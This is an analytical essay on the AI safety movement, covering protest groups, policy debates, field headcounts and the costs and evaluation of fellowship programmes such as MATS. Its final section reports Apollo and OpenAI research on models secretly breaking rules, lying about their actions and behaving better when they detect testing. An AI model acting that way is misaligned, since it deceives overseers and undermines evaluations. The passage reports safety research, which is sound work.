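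People can watch a video without changing their minds. Hank Green, whose show made the SciShow episode, said in a statement that he took the different views seriously but leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". Team Human's *#TeamHuman* asks for a little more than watching, because people sign a pledge calling for a global slowdown. Video makers with over 300 million subscribers between them promote the pledge, and the Center for AI Safety takes the signatures to lawmakers. A signature shows only that someone agreed once, but signers also give their names, email addresses and postcodes, so an organiser could contact them later.

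Fournes calls this kind of work shallower than PauseAI's, as a description rather than a criticism, because PauseAI wants people who take responsibility for the issue and bring in their friends. The distinction is fair, but PauseAI has published little about how many of its 200 monthly applicants are still active six months later. HIC is more explicit that it is too early to tell whether its volunteers will stay, take on real responsibility and build teams that can run without close staff direction, which it considers the important questions.

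Attendance at protests is growing faster than any known measure of volunteering. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a scenario in which protests double in size every seven months. Starting from 300 people in February 2026, that would give about 700 by 21 November, which fits press reports of that day's march. The scenario ends with a million people in Westminster, which would take nearly seven years at that rate, and a prime minister who agrees to negotiate a pause. One reader asked whether the number of committed volunteers would double as quickly, which matters because marches need organisers.

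### Violence and the rules against it

In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an activist's alleged threat. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

In 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was among those who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on how superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The account is evidence of what the suspect may have been reading, but it doesn't establish that any group recruited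 or encouraged the attacker. Thousands of people have discussed the book, and many of them want only a treaty.

PauseAI and several other groups forbid members to break the law. Every PauseAI member signs a code of conduct, and the organisation says it will publicly dissociate itself from anyone who advocates violence. Each national chapter uses the PauseAI name under a licence that the central organisation can revoke. In mid-2026 it was still taking over the web domains and social media accounts that chapters depend on, so it could not yet cut off a rogue chapter completely.

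These rules give PauseAI more control over its chapters than over individuals. Anyone can join a large chat server, read for months and then act alone, and a signed code would not stop them. But the code does give organisers a clear reason to remove someone who starts to talk about violence. It is also easier to defend than the rule SANE adopted against communists in 1960, because it judges members by what they do and advocate and doesn't require local leaders to investigate anyone's politics.

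Legal but more confrontational tactics are harder to agree on. In 2025 Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office for a week, after finding a short PauseAI protest too easy to ignore. Civil disobedience, such as blocking a road, may divide the movement next. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer that a radical group can help moderate ones by drawing attention to an issue, or bring down a whole movement if people are violent. She cited Insulate Britain as an example of a radical group that helped. Its roadblocks were unpopular but, according to Social Change Lab's analysis, they raised the profile of home insulation and helped moderate groups win policy changes.

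### The argument over a mass movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, made the most detailed case against these campaigns in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). He thinks the useful policies will keep changing as the technology does. A campaign to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, or to regulate models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, would already be out of date. Experts can revise their proposals in a week, but supporters who have marched for a demand may see a change as betrayal. They also can't watch the risk of extinction fall the way road-safety campaigners can watch deaths fall, so they have no agreed measure that would justify a new demand.

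Leicht expects such a movement to drift towards more popular causes, such as jobs, the environment and dislike of technology companies. Leicht also argues that it would damage existing support. Politicians take spontaneous anger seriously because they think many more voters share it, but they can dismiss it if they learn that AI safety donors organised it. Respectable policy groups would get the blame for the protesters' worst moments, particularly if they shared the same funders.

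Da Rui and Fournes answer that a representative may do nothing even after an excellent briefing, because acting would hurt them politically and no voters are asking for it. At PauseAI's February 2026 conference in the European Parliament, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group but asked for more public support. On drift, Fournes argues that a single precise demand makes a movement harder to capture, and that a constituency for a pause would also help other safety policies. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace rejects the broader fear that involving the public is very dangerous. She thinks the stakes of regulating too much are tiny compared with those of regulating too little.

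The groups' experience since then supports each side on a different point. Supporters' motives look much as Leicht predicted. The Australian teacher estimates that about half of the people who join PauseAI there care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. In August 2026 climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders launched Irreplaceable, which organised a walkout on 20 October in 50 American cities and on college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) describes about two dozen protesters in San Francisco, some with signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

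The demand has been more consistent. PauseAI has asked for a pause since 2023, and Irreplaceable's marchers asked for something close to it. Staying nonpartisan may be harder. HIC describes itself as cross-partisan, but Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists it as a partner alongside the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, both firmly on the left. A Republican candidate in an early primary state could use that list against HIC's volunteers. PauseAI US's organising director, Felix de Simone, who used to work in environmental policy, wants to avoid the kind of polarisation seen over climate change "at all costs".

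### Evidence from policy

Leicht's own best example shows that public feeling can matter. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill. Leicht credits popular opposition, which reached senators through figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, and says PauseAI's part was very small by comparison. The vote is therefore good evidence that politicians respond to voters on AI, but almost no evidence that AI safety groups need to organise those voters.

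Politicians have also acted without a mass movement. Critics of PauseAI cited what they called the "Fable ban", a one-off action by the American executive, and Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say policymakers never act without public pressure. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that governments restricted human cloning without an organised constituency, though cloning had no industry behind it comparable in size to the AI industry. ControlAI won public support from 31 of the first 70 British MPs and peers it spoke to, mostly by emailing them and asking for a meeting. But signing a statement is much easier for an MP than voting against a government that wants AI investment.

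Policies won by insiders may not last. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay parts of its AI Act. Fournes argues that public support would make such reversals harder. That is plausible, but the Nuclear Freeze had millions of supporters and still could not keep American missiles out of Europe.

PauseAI's most plausible direct effect was in Britain. In 2025 its chapter there organised an open letter in which 60 politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Press coverage of the letter revealed that the company had not given the government's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, DeepMind gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have contributed, but the company had worked with the institute before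 and might have granted access anyway.

Encode has a stronger legislative record, which supports Leicht's preference for narrow groups with a clear constituency. It co-sponsored a California bill on advanced AI that the governor vetoed in 2024, then a lighter one that became law in 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Leicht also praises Encode's work on laws against child sexual abuse material. But Encode was one of several sponsors of the California bills, and both fell far short of a pause on AI development.

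Wiblin (2026) notes in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but do not yet treat it as extremely important. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists, found that people rank extinction lowest among their worries about AI. Campaign organisers therefore need to get people to vote and volunteer on an opinion they already hold, more than they need to change people's opinions.

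Leicht's warning about discredited support has not obviously come true so far. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the main industry-backed election fund, which started with over $100 million, received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Funds favouring AI safety had become a major force in the midterm elections. Volunteers at PauseAI and HIC probably contributed little to that, since it depended on large donors and an electorate that already wanted regulation. But after a year of marches, candidates were evidently still willing to accept money from these funds.

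## What the AI programmes have produced

The people who run courses and fellowships hope to get more people doing useful work on AI safety, a result that is slower to appear and harder to observe than the marchers and votes campaigners can count. Kairos and Constellation estimate that around 2,000 research fellows will train in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. That is nearly twice as many people as the most detailed count found working in the whole field a year earlier.

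### Counting the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives a total of about 1,100 full-time equivalents working on AI safety, counting two half-time workers as one. About 600 were in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The total is consistent with 80,000 Hours' estimate of more than a thousand, up from a few dozen in 2017.

The revised version of McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 67 active technical organisations with 604 people. McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated the number of safety staff at each from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. He described each estimate as an intuitive guess.

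The method counts people at organisations known for AI safety. An academic who works on technical safety thought McAleese had substantially undercounted, because many others do such work without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. The method also overcounts in places. McAleese put 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of its staff replied that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, which would mean about six people. In 2022, discussing *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese had counted five there. Most of the centre's apparent growth therefore comes from a looser definition.

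This probably affects the whole non-technical total, which rose from 100 in 2022 to about 500 in 2025. Nearly 300 of the 500 work at organisations that existed by the end of 2022. Some of those organisations have hired since, but a fivefold rise in three years is hard to believe.

The figures for technical researchers look sounder. They doubled from 300 to 600 in three years, or about 26% a year. McAleese's fitted curve gives 21%, but it is based on the assumption that every organisation has had its present number of staff since it was founded. This makes the early totals too high, with 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, and the growth rate too low.

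Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. At 26% annual growth, the total would have reached about 1,400 by September. BlueDot's estimate of about 2,000 is higher, but a wider definition could easily explain the gap. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. 80,000 Hours thinks the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in both money and staff.

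### What alumni do next

In a recruiting notice for summer 2026, Dhan, who works for MATS, wrote that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. Another 2026 notice from MATS gave the figure as about 80% of alumni, without the graduation cutoff. The cutoff matters because recent graduates have had less time to find work. Neither notice explains how MATS traced its alumni or what counted as working in the field.

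An earlier survey gives a similar figure. In 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, 46% of the total, and 78% of those who replied said they were working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. About 85 alumni did not reply, so the true share could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of them worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. It was probably somewhat below 78%, since people who have left a field have less reason to fill in its surveys.

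The 78% also combines the 49% who had a job or internship with the 29% who were doing research independently. Independent research can be a well-funded project or something a person does between job applications. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions "for years now".

MATS found the same difficulty when it followed up fellows who had stayed on for its spring 2024 extension. Of the 18 who responded about five months later, 11 were working full time on AI safety and three had no work. Six of the 18 were independent researchers and four were doing doctorates. MATS treated the unemployment as a partial failure of its own career support, though it noted that there were fewer safety jobs than people who wanted them.

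A larger MATS survey, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 123 alumni. MATS (2026) treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact, because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to take part. When alumni explained how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Skills were the most common single answer, although the accompanying summary says they came up less often than connections and credentials. The other three answers together came up more than twice as often as skills.

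According to 80,000 Hours, more than 7,000 people have taken BlueDot's courses, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. The second figure is almost as large as McAleese's count of the entire field. The two counts probably use different definitions, though it is possible that most of the field has taken a BlueDot course.

### The cost of one additional worker

None of these figures measures a programme's counterfactual effect. If a fellowship takes 100 people and 80 of them enter AI safety, but 60 would have done so anyway, the fellowship has added 20 people to the field.

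In summer 2026 each MATS fellow got a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, or $27,000 in all. A hundred fellows would cost $2.7 million. That is $33,750 for each of the 80 who entered the field, or $135,000 for each of the 20 additional people. Housing, meals, travel, offices and staff would add to this.

The answer depends heavily on how many would have entered anyway, which nobody has measured.

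| Share who would have entered anyway | Additional workers per 100 fellows | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | $67,500 |
| 60% | 20 | $135,000 |
| 75% | 5 | $540,000 |

Costs are also rising. A technical fellow starting in January 2027 who used the full computing allowance would cost more than $60,000 in stipend and computing. At the same rates of 80% and 60%, that comes to over $300,000 for each additional worker.

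In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which gives some indirect evidence about who would have entered the field anyway. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026), a professional evaluator new to AI safety, argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered without help. The argument is reasonable, but people willing to work unpaid for a good mentor might not have been able to find one alone.

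The field also gains nobody when an alumnus takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken. If that is true of half the 20 additional workers, the cost of each remaining one doubles to $270,000. Thomas-Walters found no programme that had published evidence on this kind of displacement. 80,000 Hours says that only a small fraction of applicants for AI safety jobs typically have what employers want, and that the second-best candidate is often much weaker than the best. If so, displacement is a smaller problem for outstanding fellows than for average ones.

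The calculation leaves out what MATS considers its main benefit. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme exists to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have got there eventually. In the example, if the 60 people who would have entered anyway each started six months sooner, the field would gain 30 years of work. That could be worth as much as some of the additional careers, at least to someone who expects the critical period to be short. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months.

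### Evaluations without comparison groups

Thomas-Walters reviewed the results published by 17 AI safety programmes. None had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. Some of the highest figures were in advertising. LASR Labs' claim that 90% of alumni went on to work in AI safety or security appeared only in recruitment posts, and a figure for the Talos Fellowship, which trains people for AI policy, appeared only in a donation appeal.

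| Programme | How it got the figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four programmes | Survey, 72 replies | 78% working on alignment |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | Surveys and interviews, 18 of 36 fellows | 61% full time on AI safety |
| BlueDot, 2022 course | Staff traced 342 people online | 36% in the field; course redirected at most about 6% |
| AI Safety Camp | Outside evaluators used a survey and career records | 5–10% plausibly became researchers |
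| Talos | Alumni count | 58 of 83, or 70% |
| LASR Labs | Claim in recruitment posts | 90% |

The table doesn't show which programmes are most effective, because they admit people with different levels of experience. A fellowship that admits people who are already close to working in the field will have a high placement rate, but may have little effect on their careers. AI Safety Camp takes many beginners, so its 5–10% could represent as large an effect as a much higher rate elsewhere.

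The BlueDot and AI Safety Camp evaluations are the most informative because the evaluators did not rely only on alumni who answered a survey. For BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, staff looked up participants' LinkedIn profiles, websites and blog posts.

Holton and Yagudin used both a survey and tracking in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. They worked for Arb Research, an outside firm, although the camp commissioned the study and Arb's directors were camp alumni. Arb concluded that the camp's largest contribution was producing researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, though it conceded that some people who became more active after the camp may not have needed it. In an appeal for money, AI Safety Camp quoted a preliminary estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. This looks far cheaper than the $135,000 in the MATS example, but that example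 rests on an assumed counterfactual, and the two programmes may produce researchers with very different levels of experience.

Thomas-Walters noticed that the richest organisations tended to publish the fewest details. Kidd disputed the implication, saying the camp had probably commissioned its study because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programmes didn't need one. Kidd also said Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Those studies may be good, but applicants, other donors and rival programmes can't learn from them.

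The audit's one quick result was that ML4Good, which runs short machine learning courses for people interested in AI safety, published an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and ML4Good intends to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which would compare applicants just above a programme's cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should be similar apart from their admission, so a difference in how many work on AI safety 18 months later would mostly be due to the programme. Programmes already have the scores, and much of the career information is public, though they would need a legal basis for using old applications this way.

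A study comparing applicants a programme narrowly admitted with those it narrowly rejected would need many applicants. Suppose it compares 60 from each group and finds that 80% of those admitted and 60% of those rejected entered the field. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 36 percentage points. At $27,000 per fellow, each additional person who entered the field could have cost anywhere from $75,000 to $675,000. Most cohorts are too small even for a comparison of this size, so programmes would have to pool their data.

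Someone who selects participants for ML4Good also objected that the course exists mostly for its best three participants, whose impact may exceed that of the other twelve combined. A study of borderline applicants would miss those three. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the course. Both points seem right, so the proposed study could help a funder decide whether to expand a programme but not whether to close it.

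Other commenters wanted MATS to choose at random among its strongest applicants for one round. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, that useful results would take 6 to 18 months, and that every cohort matters when AI is only a few years from matching human abilities. These are serious objections to randomising, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to past applicants, which would take nothing away from any fellow or mentor.

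### Alumni at AI companies

A placement at an AI company could count as a success or as harm. In the 2024 MATS survey, one person (1.4% of respondents) reported working on AI capabilities, or making AI more powerful. MATS later named three such alumni, two of whom had replied too late to be counted. One worked on start-ups meant to help AI safety, and two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. One of the two at Anthropic described the job as "Alignment and pretraining".

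These numbers are small, but they depend on how people describe their own jobs. One alumnus of the spring 2024 extension also joined a leading AI company in a technical role outside safety. MATS found no clear case in that group of someone who had planned to join such a company and then did.

People who favour these jobs point out that the companies control the most advanced models. A safety researcher inside can test a method on a new model before its release and argue with the people who decide whether to release it. If everyone worried about catastrophe stayed away, release decisions would fall to people who worry less about it.

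Critics reply that safety work can also make a product easier to sell. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it helped turn language models into popular chatbots. Kidd says people in the field still seriously disagree about whether the technique has been good or bad for safety.

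In November 2026 the dispute became a public campaign against Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to the field. The Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, as The Next Web reported that month in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #86* counted over 1,000 signatures by 24 November, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they presumably had different reasons for signing.

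Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming regardless, and that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the forefront than to leave that place to others. This argument holds only if Anthropic's participation doesn't speed up the race much, and if Anthropic behaves differently from its rivals when caution would put it at a disadvantage. The February decision is evidence against the second condition. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a company pausing alone would lose its lead to another, but almost any company could use the same reasoning to justify continuing.

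The argument affects newcomers directly, because Anthropic staff mentor MATS fellows and the company runs its own fellowship. Someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour is more likely to reduce risk than someone who makes pretraining more efficient, even if they share an employer, so a newcomer doesn't have to settle whether Anthropic should exist. Programmes could help by reporting how many alumni work on each kind of team, as well as how many work in "AI safety".

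### A few donors

For most of 2022 the field seemed about to have more money than it could spend. In February Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started a charity called the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million within the year. In November FTX went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned. A court later sent Bankman-Fried to prison for fraud.

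The collapse harmed even organisations that had already received their grants, because the company's creditors could try to recover the money. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to repay nearly $27 million. People who had left a job or a doctorate expecting a grant had to find another income. MacArthur, by contrast, gave several years' warning and a final round of grants when it left the nuclear field.

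AI safety kept growing after FTX collapsed, largely because Coefficient Giving continued to fund it and because ChatGPT came out the same month and attracted many newcomers. The collapse left the field even more dependent on one foundation. AI Safety Camp, which had no major funder, had 130 participants working on 26 projects when its organisers warned that it would probably end unless donors gave $28,000, enough for a minimal version the following year. The camp survived, but its organisers had been running out of personal savings.

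The Long-Term Future Fund, which often paid for MATS fellows' extensions, is closing, according to a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum. EA Funds, which ran it, is starting a Transformative AI Fund with full-time staff.

Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public could create many new donors among its employees. The field would then depend less on Coefficient Giving, but its income would depend partly on the share price of a company it is supposed to scrutinise.

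### Too few mentors and managers

Money can't quickly produce experienced people. Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek's review, which found the field short of senior mentors, experienced operations staff, grant-makers and people who run programmes. Junior researchers are probably the least scarce. Kairos and Constellation expect 2,000 fellows to train for research in 2026 and only about 300 to train for anything else. IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it.

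The field can't employ 2,000 new researchers a year at its present size. If it has between 1,100 and 2,000 workers and grows by 26% a year, it adds roughly 300 to 500 jobs annually. Not every fellow needs a new job, since some are still students, some already work in the field and some do more than one fellowship. AI companies and universities also hire people who aren't included in these counts. Even so, many fellows will compete for the same posts, which makes it more likely that a fellow who gets one displaces another candidate.

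Mentors are the other limit. Kidd calls them, rather than the fellows, MATS's main client, and says that "strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows". At an hour a week for 12 weeks, 300 fellows would need 3,600 hours of meetings a year, only about as much as two people work. Reading drafts and choosing applicants takes more time, but the total still looks small compared with what 300 fellows can do. The shortage is probably of people who have enough experience and are willing to mentor at all. Alumni reported getting less from mentors who had little time or had seldom mentored before, so a programme that expands by accepting weaker mentors may do less for each fellow it adds.

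Managers are scarce partly because the programmes mostly train researchers. Even most of the student organisers Kairos supports have gone on to pursue research.

### Training juniors while AI does more of the research

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. They could take over the work that junior researchers usually start with, such as coding and running a mentor's experiments. A mentor with a spare hour a week might get more results by instructing AI agents than by advising a fellow.

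How soon AI could take over researchers' work also affects what a programme gets for its money. If an additional worker costs $135,000 to recruit and train, that is less than $7,000 a year over a twenty-year career, but $45,000 a year if AI takes over the job after three years. Short timelines favour quick programmes over doctorates, but reduce the return on the quick programmes too.

There are good reasons to keep training people. A researcher who can direct many agents may achieve more than a whole team did in 2022, and somebody has to choose which questions are worth the computing time. Safety research especially needs human judgement, because an AI system shouldn't be the only judge of whether systems like it can be trusted. MATS already seems to be moving towards training researchers for this role, since its larger computing allowance makes most sense if fellows will manage many experiments.

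80,000 Hours expects the social and entrepreneurial skills used in running programmes to be hard to automate and to become more valuable. This is plausible, though 80,000 Hours made the prediction while encouraging readers to take up such work. Officials and voters will probably also want to hear from people rather than AI systems for some time. Recruits who learn to do only one kind of experiment are the most vulnerable to automation.

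### From careers to lower risk

No programme has shown that it made a catastrophe less likely. Kidd says that this can't be observed directly in the near term, and that the things people can measure instead may be highly misleading. MATS fellows have helped write more than 150 papers, with over 7,800 citations, but a citation shows only that another researcher mentioned the work. The effect could even be negative. 80,000 Hours disagrees, but acknowledges that some people think the field has done more harm than good by advertising AI's economic potential or by associating safety with liberal politics.

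Apollo Research provides the most complete evidence linking a training programme to a safer model. Its head, Marius Hobbhahn, says that Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS. In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI reported an attempt to stop AI models from secretly breaking rules, for example by lying about what they had done. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about principles against such behaviour before acting. In their tests, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

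That is a large improvement in a behaviour that could matter a great deal in a more powerful system. But the researchers found that the models sometimes realised they were being tested and behaved better when they did, so the tests may exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI might also have developed a similar method without Apollo. And a lower rate of deception in one company's tests is far from proof of a lower chance of catastrophe, which also depends on what other companies build and how governments respond.
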